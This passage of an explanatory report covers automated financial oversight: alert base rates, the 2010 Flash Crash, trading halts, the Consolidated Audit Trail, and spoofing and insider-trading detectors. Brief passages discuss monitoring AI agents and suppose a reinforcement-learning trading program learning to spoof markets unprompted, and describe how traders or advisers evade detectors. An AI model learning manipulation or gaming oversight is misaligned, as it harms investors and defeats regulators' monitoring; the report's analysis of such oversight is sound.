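# Automated Regulators of Automated Industries

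## Why regulators automate their oversight, and how

In automated oversight, software checks, permits or stops regulated activity, and people review only part of what the software does. Regulators rely on it in stock markets, banking, radio spectrum and air traffic, where there is too much activity, or it happens too fast, for their staff to follow. Some have begun to consider it for artificial intelligence (AI).

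A regulator writes the rules for an activity, licenses the people and companies that engage in it, monitors them, investigates suspected breaches and punishes proven ones. Banking shows why regulators exist. Checking whether a bank is sound would cost any one depositor far more than it was worth, and each depositor would be tempted to leave the job to the others. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes supervision as the solution, with consumers delegating the monitoring to an authority that has the expertise and scale to do it.

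That authority has never had enough staff to look at everything. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study of financial supervisors, says that assessing every risky activity of a single financial institution is impractical even in developed countries, and that hiring more supervisors is not viable in most places. The standard response is risk-based supervision, in which the authority ranks activities by risk and assigns its staff to the riskiest. This works only as long as the authority can tell which activities those are.

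### Where human review breaks down

The most obvious difficulty is volume. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. Banking supervisors handle less data, but still far more than they can read. Brookings' *Case for placing AI at the heart of digitally robust financial regulation* cites a 2019 estimate by Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, that the Bank received 65 billion pieces of data a year from the firms it oversaw. Carney compared reviewing it all to having every supervisor read the complete works of Shakespeare twice a week.

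Regulators also face a problem of speed that extra staff would not solve. Traditional supervision relies on periodic reports and scheduled examinations, and trouble can start and spread between them. In some industries, an event can be over before a person has time to respond. A trading program can place and cancel an order in a fraction of a second, and two aircraft on converging paths may leave their pilots well under a minute to react. An official who reads about such an event afterwards can punish someone or change a rule, but it is too late to prevent the harm.

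Regulators also automate because behaviour can change faster than the rules. Rule-writers need to know roughly what an activity looks like, and in AI that knowledge quickly goes out of date. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counted more than 20 new frontier models, those at the leading edge of capability, between late 2025 and July 2026. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that, over the same period, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI still covered only systems that predate generative AI. A regulated firm's conduct can even change without any decision by the firm. If a supplier updates a model that many lenders use, each lender may notice a shift in its own results that is too small to act on, while the shifts across all lenders add up to serious harm.

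Software relieves some of these pressures more than others. It sorts large volumes well, and it can act quickly if someone has given it the authority. It helps much less with change, because a detector built to catch past misconduct may miss new kinds until someone notices and retunes it.

### What the software does, and who runs it

Much oversight software works after the fact. It keeps an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what each party did, and searches it for signs of a breach. When it finds one, it produces an alert, marking the case for further review. In 2019 FINRA described running almost 200 algorithmic "patterns" over trading records to look for more than 300 threat scenarios, including market manipulation and insider trading. By 2025 its surveillance covered all trading in US-listed shares and options, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

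Other software grants permission before an activity begins. A radio device queries a database to find out which channels it may use. A drone operator submits a flight plan, and a program compares it with the other plans for that airspace. This works well for rules that reduce to a measurement, such as a distance or a signal strength, but badly for open-ended standards such as "reasonable care". Reed and colleagues observe that judges decide whether a person took reasonable care by imagining themselves in that person's position. There is no agreed way to turn this into a test a program can run.

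Software can also intervene while events unfold, as when an exchange's computers halt trading after a sudden price fall or cockpit equipment signals the pilot to climb. Mistakes are hardest to contain in this kind of intervention. A mistaken halt takes effect before anyone has checked it, whereas a reviewer can discard a bad alert and an applicant can appeal a wrongly refused permit.

Researchers often classify these tools by the agency's task instead. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports that 64 of 142 US federal agencies surveyed in 2019 had planned, piloted or put into use some form of machine learning. It sorts the uses into five groups, including enforcement, adjudication and services to the public. Sorting by task works well for an inventory, but sorting by timing is more useful for judging risk, because timing determines how long people have to catch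 an error.

Who operates the software also matters. Sometimes the agency does, and financial regulators call their own tools suptech, short for supervisory technology, a term the Monetary Authority of Singapore coined in 2017. Sometimes a private body operates it with the government's approval. FINRA, for example, is a self-regulatory organisation, which federal law makes responsible for supervising its member firms. In radio and drone traffic, the approved body may be a company selling a service. Sometimes the regulated firm runs the checks itself, as banks do when they screen customers' payments for signs of crime. The industry calls such compliance tools regtech.

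Each operator has a weakness. An agency can compare firms, but it depends on the data they send. A firm knows its own customers best but may have little reason to look hard at them. Brookings suggests that this is why banks' fraud detection has generally been ahead of their money-laundering detection, since fraud costs them money, whereas they usually never learn whether their reports of suspected laundering were useful. A self-regulatory organisation can see across many firms, but its members are the firms it polices.

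The number of financial authorities that report using suptech has grown quickly. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a global survey in which 171 authorities reported live tools by 2024, up from 54 in 2022, and the World Economic Forum (2025) gives a later figure of 197 authorities in 140 countries. These counts are self-reported, and an authority needs only one working tool to be included. Only a few authorities say suptech has become integral to how they supervise.

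### The arithmetic of rare offences

Software that searches for misconduct can flag an innocent case (a false positive) or miss a guilty or dangerous one (a false negative). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. When offences are rare, most of the flagged cases tend to be false positives.

In an example with invented numbers, a market produces 1 billion events, of which 100 are abusive. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 in every 10,000 innocent events.

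| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Innocent (999,999,900) | about 100,000 | about 999.9 million |

The detector sounds excellent, and yet reviewers receive about 100,000 alerts containing 90 real cases. Fewer than one alert in a thousand points to abuse. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

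where p is the proportion of events that are abusive (here 1 in 10 million), d is the proportion of abusive events that the detector catches (0.9) and f is the proportion of innocent events that it flags (0.0001). The result is about 0.09%.

At ten minutes an alert, the review takes some 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years for one full-time employee. If the billion events represent a single day's trading, the regulator needs more than 2,000 reviewers. Catching all 100 abusive events instead of 90 would barely change the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in a million would reduce it to about 1,090 alerts and 180 hours, although more than nine in ten alerts would still be false alarms.

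People tend to misjudge such problems because they attend to the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) showed how this affects software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagines a small installation that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Axelsson's inputs were guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on the detection rate. At the lower false alarm rate, detecting 70% of intrusions instead of 100% only reduces the genuine share from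 67% to 58%.

Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, so intrusions would make up an even smaller share of the records. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) adds that each additional attribute a system monitors gives innocent people another way to match a suspicious profile by chance.

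"False-positive rate" has two meanings that are often confused. Brookings uses it for the share of *alerts* that concern innocent activity, which it puts at over 90% for American banks' money-laundering monitoring. Axelsson uses it for the share of innocent *events* that set off an alarm. The invented detector above has a rate of 99.9% by the first definition and 0.01% by the second, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different rates for it and both be accurate.

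### How the bottleneck moves

The detector in the example has cut the material for review by a factor of about 10,000, to an amount that people could conceivably get through. They still have to review it, so the system is now limited by how many alerts they can investigate properly.

FINRA's figures are consistent with a limit of this kind. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of market events it processed each day more than doubled, while its market-abuse referrals to other authorities fell from 1,781 to 1,369 a year and its new disciplinary actions fell from 808 to 730. Better behaviour by brokers or a change in priorities could also explain these declines, and FINRA cautions that its count of formal actions leaves out many investigations that ended without one.

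Reviewers may stop reading automated alerts when there are too many to keep up with. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers of health data who received thousands of statistical alerts a day. They gave up on the alerts, went back to inspecting the data by hand, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators that did not appear first on the screen. One problem was that the alerts had no usable ranking. Reviewers also could not tell whether few alerts meant that public health was stable or that the system's thresholds were wrong.

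A regulator can lighten the load by grouping alerts that concern the same trader, ranking them by seriousness, or having a second program carry out the initial review. All of these hand more of the judgment to software, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Officials who have learned to ignore alarms let offenders go, but those with automation bias may penalise innocent people because the program ranked them highly, or treat the absence of an alert as proof that all is well.

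To catch this, Engstrom and colleagues propose that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the software, and compare the results. The method should work well for cases such as benefit claims, where errors are common enough to turn up in a modest sample. It would work poorly for rare offences. In the invented market, the 10 abusive events that the detector missed lie among nearly a billion unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to examine about 100 million events to expect to find one of them. A regulator in that position needs another test, such as planting simulated abuse in the data and seeing whether the software flags it.

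### Why the older cases matter for AI

People who design AI regulation face large volumes, high speeds and rapid change at once. They worry most about AI agents, which receive a goal from a user, choose their own steps towards it and can make payments or carry out transactions directly. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards no longer controls the risk. They say reviewers would need access to logs and test results while the system runs, and possibly the authority to suspend it, and that this is "only really possible through automation".

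AI may also be easier to monitor than the people it replaces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI research, notes that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work. Continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents, though it would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for human employees. But stock-market surveillance also starts with a complete record, and the base-rate arithmetic applies to an agent's logs as much as to a broker's orders.

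The older industries have run such systems at full scale, in some cases for decades, and their failures are on record, while AI regulators still have mostly plans. Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which the regulator's own AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them and watch for patterns across the market in near real time. Human supervisors would keep the key decisions, including whether to intervene. This safeguard would limit how fast the regulator could act, because the agents could alert officials to problems sooner, but the officials would still need time to decide what to do.

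## US stock markets: recording every order after the 2010 crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, before any official could have decided what to do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, responded by having exchanges and brokers install automatic controls that stop trading or block orders in an emergency. It also required a database of orders in US shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The first new trading halts took effect within weeks, but the CAT took until 2024 to complete. Its cost, privacy risks and ownership are still in dispute.

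### From blue sheets to audit trails

For several decades, a regulator that wanted to know who had traded a share sent brokers a questionnaire, called a "blue sheet" after the colour of the paper. Trading grew so much that in the late 1980s the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with a standard electronic format. Brokers could answer faster, but the regulator still had to suspect something before it knew what to ask. The answers also covered only completed trades, so they left out the many orders that never led to one, including any that a manipulator may have placed purely to mislead other traders and then cancelled.

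In 1996 the SEC accused the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, of failing to police dealers who had coordinated their prices on the Nasdaq market. To settle the case, the association agreed to build the first broad record of orders, which became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) and covered orders and trades in Nasdaq shares. A group of options exchanges had to build a similar system after a settlement in 2000, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment that reviews this history.

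OATS later expanded to all listed shares but still had large gaps. In a letter responding to the SEC's request, FINRA's corporate secretary explains that OATS took data directly only from FINRA's own members (Asquith, 2026). It left out activity on the exchanges, the exchanges' quotes, options, and the orders that exchange market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) placed for themselves. FINRA filled some of the gaps by making a separate deal with each exchange for its records, which it then checked and converted to a common format. The SEC describes combining these sources as cumbersome and error-prone.

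### The Flash Crash

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, published the fullest official account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. Markets were already falling on May 6 because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 "E-Mini" futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index.

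The group used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the group had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in a similar sale earlier that year.

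At 2:45:28 the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds to prevent a further cascade of sales. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover.

Shares kept falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price movements so that staff could check that the data were right and the firm could bear the risk. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", absurd offers such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values minutes earlier, and the exchanges and FINRA later cancelled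 them. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m.

CME disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund group, pointing out that the group's sales made up less than 9% of E-Mini volume while they lasted. In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader who had placed large sell orders in the E-Mini that day without intending to trade. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains contested. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, even though all his orders had gone through a single exchange that kept its own records.

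In the stock market, investigators lacked even the records to work out when the buyers disappeared. They needed to rebuild the order books, the lists of unfilled orders to buy and sell at each price, but a share traded on many exchanges and private venues, and each kept records in its own way. Asquith cites the SEC's later finding that the available data were not good enough to rebuild these books accurately or completely. Investigators took almost five months to produce the joint report on a crash that had lasted minutes.

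### Stopping trading automatically

The stock market already had automatic halts in 2010. Exchanges had introduced them after the crash of October 1987, but the Dow Jones index had to fall 10% to trigger one, and on 6 May it fell slightly less than that. Today the exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

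These halts don't apply when a single share collapses but the index does not. In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. But the pause began only after a trade had happened at a bad price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy company's shares.

From 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced those pauses. It calculates a reference price, usually the average over the previous five minutes, and blocks trades too far above or below it. For most of the day the band for a large company's shares is 5% either way, so if the reference price is $100, they can trade only between $95 and $105. When the price reaches the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to bring it back. If they fail, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an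 auction. The band prevents large falls within a few seconds, but it moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way over a day.

The market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities triggered 1,278 halts in 471 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely when the fund or its holdings stop trading, so the halts made some funds harder to price when investors most needed reliable prices.

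The limits also depend on correct data. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands halted trading in about 40 securities. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost 99% of their value. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades, which was possible because trades can be reversed for some time after they happen.

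### Checking orders before they reach the market

Trading halts take effect after prices have moved. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, instead requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had let customers send orders directly under the broker's name without any checks, a practice known as "naked access". Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

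The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 enforcement order traces the loss to a software update. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. The code reused a marker that had once switched on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to update one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

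When the market opened, orders carrying the marker triggered the old function on that server. The function split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once the customer's order was filled. But Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares in 2005, so the function kept sending orders. It generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

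Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not set these up as alerts, and staff did not act on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight had risk checks, but in the wrong places. It checked many orders as they arrived from customers, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders. It had no adequate check on orders leaving for the exchanges. Such a check could have compared what was going out with what had come in. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. By then, outside investors had rescued Knight and it had merged with a competitor.

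### How the CAT follows an order

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613 to help investigators explain events like the Flash Crash, since halts and risk checks would not have helped with that. The rule required FINRA and the exchanges to plan and build a consolidated audit trail (CAT) together, and the SEC approved their plan in 2016. The first contractor, Thesys, fell behind schedule, so in 2019 FINRA and the exchanges replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, which still operates the system. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, they told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

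Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive an order, route it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute any part of it. Software then links the reports. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. The first exchange fills its whole order, while the second fills 100 shares and the broker cancels the other 300. The broker and the two exchanges each see only part of this activity. But when the broker routes an order, it attaches an identifier, which both it and the exchange include in their reports. The software uses the identifier to match the reports and gives the whole chain a common reference, so an analyst can trace what happened to all 1,000 shares. If one firm reports the identifier wrongly, the software can't link that firm's report to the other's until someone corrects the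 error.

The recorded sequence of events also depends on the brokers' clocks. Most brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, so two compliant clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Trading programs can place and cancel orders many times in that interval. If two firms act almost simultaneously, the CAT may therefore not show which acted first.

The CAT can help regulators explain a crash but not stop one, because they do not see the data live. Under the 2016 plan, firms report each day's activity by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and have until the third day to correct errors. The corrected and linked record is due on the fifth day, although regulators can look at the unfinished version sooner. This is much better than gathering records from each exchange, and it gives FINRA's detection models a single dataset to search.

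The CAT covers shares and share options but not futures, which the CFTC regulates, so it would not include the fund group's E-Mini sales in May 2010 or Sarao's orders. An investigator tracing a similar crash from futures into shares would still have to combine data from two systems.

### Ten times the data

The CAT's planners badly underestimated how much data it would collect. The SEC's April 2026 concept release sets the early estimates beside later figures:

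| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion (2016 plan) | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion (2016 plan) | about 611 billion (2024) |
| Median daily options quotes | 8.8 billion (January 2017) | 243.8 billion (March 2025) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million (2016 estimate) | $248 million (2025 budget); about $156 million (2026 budget) |

Options account for some of the sharpest growth in the data. A single company's shares can have hundreds of options, with different prices and expiry dates, and market makers' programs may update their quotes for all of them whenever the share price moves. Most of these quotes never lead to a trade, but the CAT must still process them, so the cost of surveillance depends largely on how trading firms write their software. Longer trading hours, which several exchanges want, could increase the cost further.

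The cost per record was lower than planned. The 2016 figures imply about $3.80 per million records, while dividing the 2025 budget by the previous year's volume gives about $1.60. Better forecasts would have let the SEC anticipate the bill, but would not have reduced the cost of storing the data.

Savings since then have come mostly from reducing what the system has to do. In September 2025 the SEC allowed the operators to scale back some requirements. That December the operators proposed further cuts that would save an estimated $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. Even after the reductions, the 2026 budget is almost three times the 2016 estimate.

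### Who decides and who pays

The SEC sets the requirements under Rule 613, while the exchanges and FINRA run the system through a jointly owned company, CAT LLC. Asquith argues that the SEC should bear the consequences of its design choices, and that the joint company cannot make decisions well. As of June 2026, the company had 28 members with one vote each, and important decisions needed 19 votes. Four groups of commonly owned exchanges held 21 of the votes, and as few as two groups could block a decision. FINRA had one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of US share trading.

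The members have fought longest over how to divide the bill. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third each to the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA, and let the exchanges and FINRA pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, challenged it. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the SEC's order because the agency had not justified letting the whole cost fall on brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

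The ruling left the CAT operating without an approved source of income. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected no revenue and $156 million in expenses, which a reserve of $119 million would cover until about the end of September. Citadel Securities sued CAT LLC in January 2026 and pressed the SEC for the return of that $119 million, which it said CAT LLC had collected unlawfully in fees, according to Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC* (2026). In February the SEC refused to make CAT LLC stop spending the money.

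The SEC approved a replacement formula in March 2026, and FINRA (2026) filed new broker fees for May to December. The ASA and others returned to the Eleventh Circuit within days to challenge the formula. When the exchanges and FINRA proposed the formula, Citadel Securities (2025) had objected that it exceeded the SEC's legal authority.

### Removing the investors' names

The original plan would have recorded who placed each order, including the person's name, address, date of birth and social security number. A regulator could then have seen at once when one person was trading through several brokers. But the database would have been an obvious target for hackers, and it would have let the government see the investments of millions of people who weren't suspected of any wrongdoing.

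The SEC removed this information in stages. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals from reporting. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete the data they already held. The CAT still uses coded identifiers to link one customer's orders across brokers, but regulators turn to other sources to find out who that customer is, including the electronic blue sheets, which date from the 1980s.

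The removals have not ended the constitutional challenge. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a legal group that opposes what it sees as government overreach, has represented investors in a lawsuit since 2024. The investors argue that collecting their trading records without suspicion is an unlawful search and violates their rights to due process and free association. The court suspended the case in July 2025 at the SEC's request and later extended the pause to July 2026. The SEC then asked for another six months, which the NCLA opposed.

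Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the ASA also cited a leak of SEC case files that summer as evidence that the agency could not keep personal data safe. The leak did not come from the CAT, but it is relevant to who should hold the data. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has defended the CAT as a tool regulators need to catch misconduct across markets. Removing names makes a breach less harmful but adds a step to each investigation that needs them.

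### The SEC's plan to take over

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613 and run the CAT itself. Exchanges and brokers would still report largely the same data, but directly to the SEC or a contractor it chose. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the changes would make the CAT "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

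Groups that had fought over the old arrangement mostly support the change. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade association for large brokers and investment banks, among those that favoured funding through Congress. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the existing structure for cost overruns and "insular decision making". The ASA, which has called the CAT a "honeypot" for hackers, also welcomed the proposal.

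They agree partly because brokers and exchanges would no longer be billed directly. Those firms may still pay indirectly, since Asquith suggests recovering the cost through the fees the SEC already charges on share sales. One agency would control both the CAT's design and its budget, which should discourage expensive requirements. But surveillance of the whole market would then depend on Congress funding it each year. The plan would not resolve the NCLA's objection, because the government would hold the trading records directly.

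FINRA and the exchanges do most of the daily surveillance, so they also need assurance that they will keep access to the data. Nasdaq and Cboe, another exchange group, have asked for equal access for all self-regulatory organisations. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could continue to operate the system under the SEC. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 and has not set a date for a final rule. Until it adopts one, Rule 613 stays in force and the exchanges and FINRA remain responsible for the CAT.

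## Detecting market abuse by trading algorithms

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows regulators what traders did, but not which of them broke the law. Software that searches such records for known patterns of abuse works best when the abuse leaves a distinctive trace in one trader's orders. It works less well when a program has learned to manipulate prices without anyone telling it to, or when several programs make excessive profits without communicating. In those cases, it may be unclear whether anyone broke the law.

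### From order data to a case

To build most detectors, a specialist first describes a form of abuse as a sequence of events. In wash trading, for example, people trade with themselves to make a share look more popular than it is. A rule to catch this might search for purchases and sales of the same share, at the same time and price, by accounts with a common owner.

A rule like this gives only a yes or a no. Many systems also combine several measurements into a score, so that analysts can start with the most suspicious cases. Someone must decide how high a score triggers an alert. Abuse is so rare that most alerts will be false at almost any practical threshold.

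An analyst who receives an alert first looks for an innocent explanation, such as a data error or a news story that gave everyone a reason to trade. If there is none, the analyst may check the trader's history and ask the broker for an explanation. Investigators can then obtain messages, phone recordings and the trading program's code, which often matter more in court than the orders. FINRA can discipline its own members but must refer other suspects to the SEC. The SEC can sue them, but only prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

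Trading firms run similar software on their own staff and customers. In *Renaissance at market speed*, a speech to heads of trading, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi (2026) called market participants "the first line of defence" and said that their reports give the FCA invaluable leads. A regulator that relies on these reports can also miss abuse that the firms' software fails to detect.

### How a spoofing detector works

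Spoofers try to mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Sarao, the trader whom US authorities linked to the Flash Crash, pleaded guilty to spoofing.

Suppose that buyers are offering $20.00 for a share and sellers are asking $20.02. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A trader who wants 500 shares cheaply places a genuine order to buy them at $19.98, then places orders to sell 20,000 shares at slightly above $20.02. Other firms' programs treat the large sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall and lower their own prices. Within a second someone sells the trader 500 shares at $19.98, and the trader cancels the sell orders. The trader can then reverse the trick to resell the shares at a higher price. Each round earns only a few dollars, but a program can repeat it thousands of times.

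A detector turns this story into measurements. If other traders were showing orders to buy 5,000 shares and sell 5,000 near the market price, it might calculate the following:

| Measurement | Value in the example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cancelled orders compared with the filled order | 40 to 1 | The large orders may have served the small one |
| Sell orders as a share of all orders near the market price | Rises from 50% to 82% | The trader made supply look much larger |
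| Time from the purchase to the cancellations | 20 milliseconds | The purchase may have triggered the cancellations |
| Times the trader repeated the sequence that day | 300 | A change of mind is an unlikely explanation |

Cancelled orders alone are weak evidence of market abuse, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders. A market maker who wants to sell 1,000 shares may offer 1,000 on each of five exchanges, then cancel the other four offers when someone accepts one. Until then, other traders see 5,000 shares for sale, although the market maker wants to sell only 1,000.

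An honest market maker may also cancel sell orders just after buying, as the spoofer did. It may conclude from the purchase that the price is falling and its asking price is too high. But it now holds shares that it wants to resell, so it will usually place new sell orders at a lower price. The spoofer has no such reason to replace the cancelled orders. A good detector therefore also checks whether the trader replaced them. Each added condition prevents some false alarms but gives spoofers another way to avoid detection, for example by varying the size of their orders or splitting them between brokers.

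In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial for spoofing in the United States. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders had led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. These figures made an innocent explanation hard to believe, but prosecutors didn't rely on them alone. The programmer who wrote Coscia's software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

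### The SEC's tools in 2020

Insider trading is harder to recognise from orders because an illegal order may be identical to a legal one. Someone who buys shares before a takeover because of a tip from the company's lawyer may place the same order as someone who guessed well. Engstrom and colleagues describe two tools that the SEC was using against insider trading in 2020.

ARTEMIS, a system used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), looked for repeat insider traders. Software first sorted companies' announcements by the words they contained, to find events that might have moved the share price. If an examiner reviewing the results suspected insider trading, SEC staff sent out blue-sheet requests for trading records in that share. ARTEMIS then compared each trader's behaviour with the trader's own history and with a database of more than 6 billion records, and picked out anything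 unusual. It did not learn from labelled examples of guilt and innocence, because nobody knew which of the apparently innocent traders in past data had escaped notice.

ATLAS, a newer tool, looked for first-time offenders. It used about half a dozen measurements that specialists had chosen, and divided traders into those who had lost money on a trade and those who had gained. It learned from the losers what normal trading looked like, then flagged any winners who did not fit that pattern. This was a clever way to work without labeled examples, since people with inside information seldom lose money on it. But a skilled investor might also trade differently from the losers and be flagged.

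When the SEC tested ATLAS on old data, it identified all or nearly all of the proven cases of insider trading. This result alone does not show that ATLAS is accurate, because a program that flagged every trader would do just as well. The test also needed to count the innocent people ATLAS flagged. The proven cases may also have been easier to spot than others, since investigators had already solved them.

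A related weakness was that both tools used records the SEC had requested because it already suspected misconduct, so they compared suspects mostly with other suspects. Engstrom and colleagues expected the CAT to help by supplying records of ordinary trading.

Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Banker Snared by AI as U.S. Government Embraces New Tech* (2019) reports that an SEC algorithm spotted suspicious trading by a former Goldman Sachs banker, who was about to go to prison for it when the article was published.

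A third tool searched for fraud among investment advisers, using a form that those managing more than $25 million had to file each year. Software identified the topics in each form. A model trained on advisers whom staff had previously referred for enforcement then ranked each adviser as a high, medium or low priority. The model could learn whom staff tended to suspect rather than who was committing fraud. An adviser who knew how the model worked could also word its form to get a lower ranking.

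Investigators didn't have to use the rankings, and many were not persuaded by a "high risk" label alone on dozens of pages of text. They wanted to know which passage had caused the label, so the SEC's technologists worked on explanations. Staff in one regional office also checked how often an examination confirmed a problem the tool had flagged. Engstrom and colleagues did not consider this check or the ATLAS test rigorous, because neither included the random sample of hand-worked cases they recommend.

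There is much less public information about how these tools have performed since, and none of the three accounts cited here gives error rates. *AI Adoption at the SEC Could Strengthen Market Oversight and Investor Protection* (Askanazi, Song and Martynova, 2026) describes an AI task force that the SEC set up in August 2025, which could extend the use of AI in surveillance, examinations and enforcement. In March 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins set out plans to use AI to detect unusual activity while keeping human review of enforcement decisions, according to *SEC Chair Paul S. Atkins outlines AI strategy to detect fraud* (2026), a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. *How AI helps regulators protect and inform investors*, a blog post from the compliance software vendor Saifr, says that FINRA and the SEC use AI mostly to predict risk, choose whom to examine and help investors.

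### Manipulation that nobody programmed

Coscia's prosecutors could cite his instructions to his programmer. They might have had no such evidence if he had used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the highest reward. If the reward is profit, and placing large orders and cancelling them increases profit, the program may learn to spoof without anyone instructing it to.

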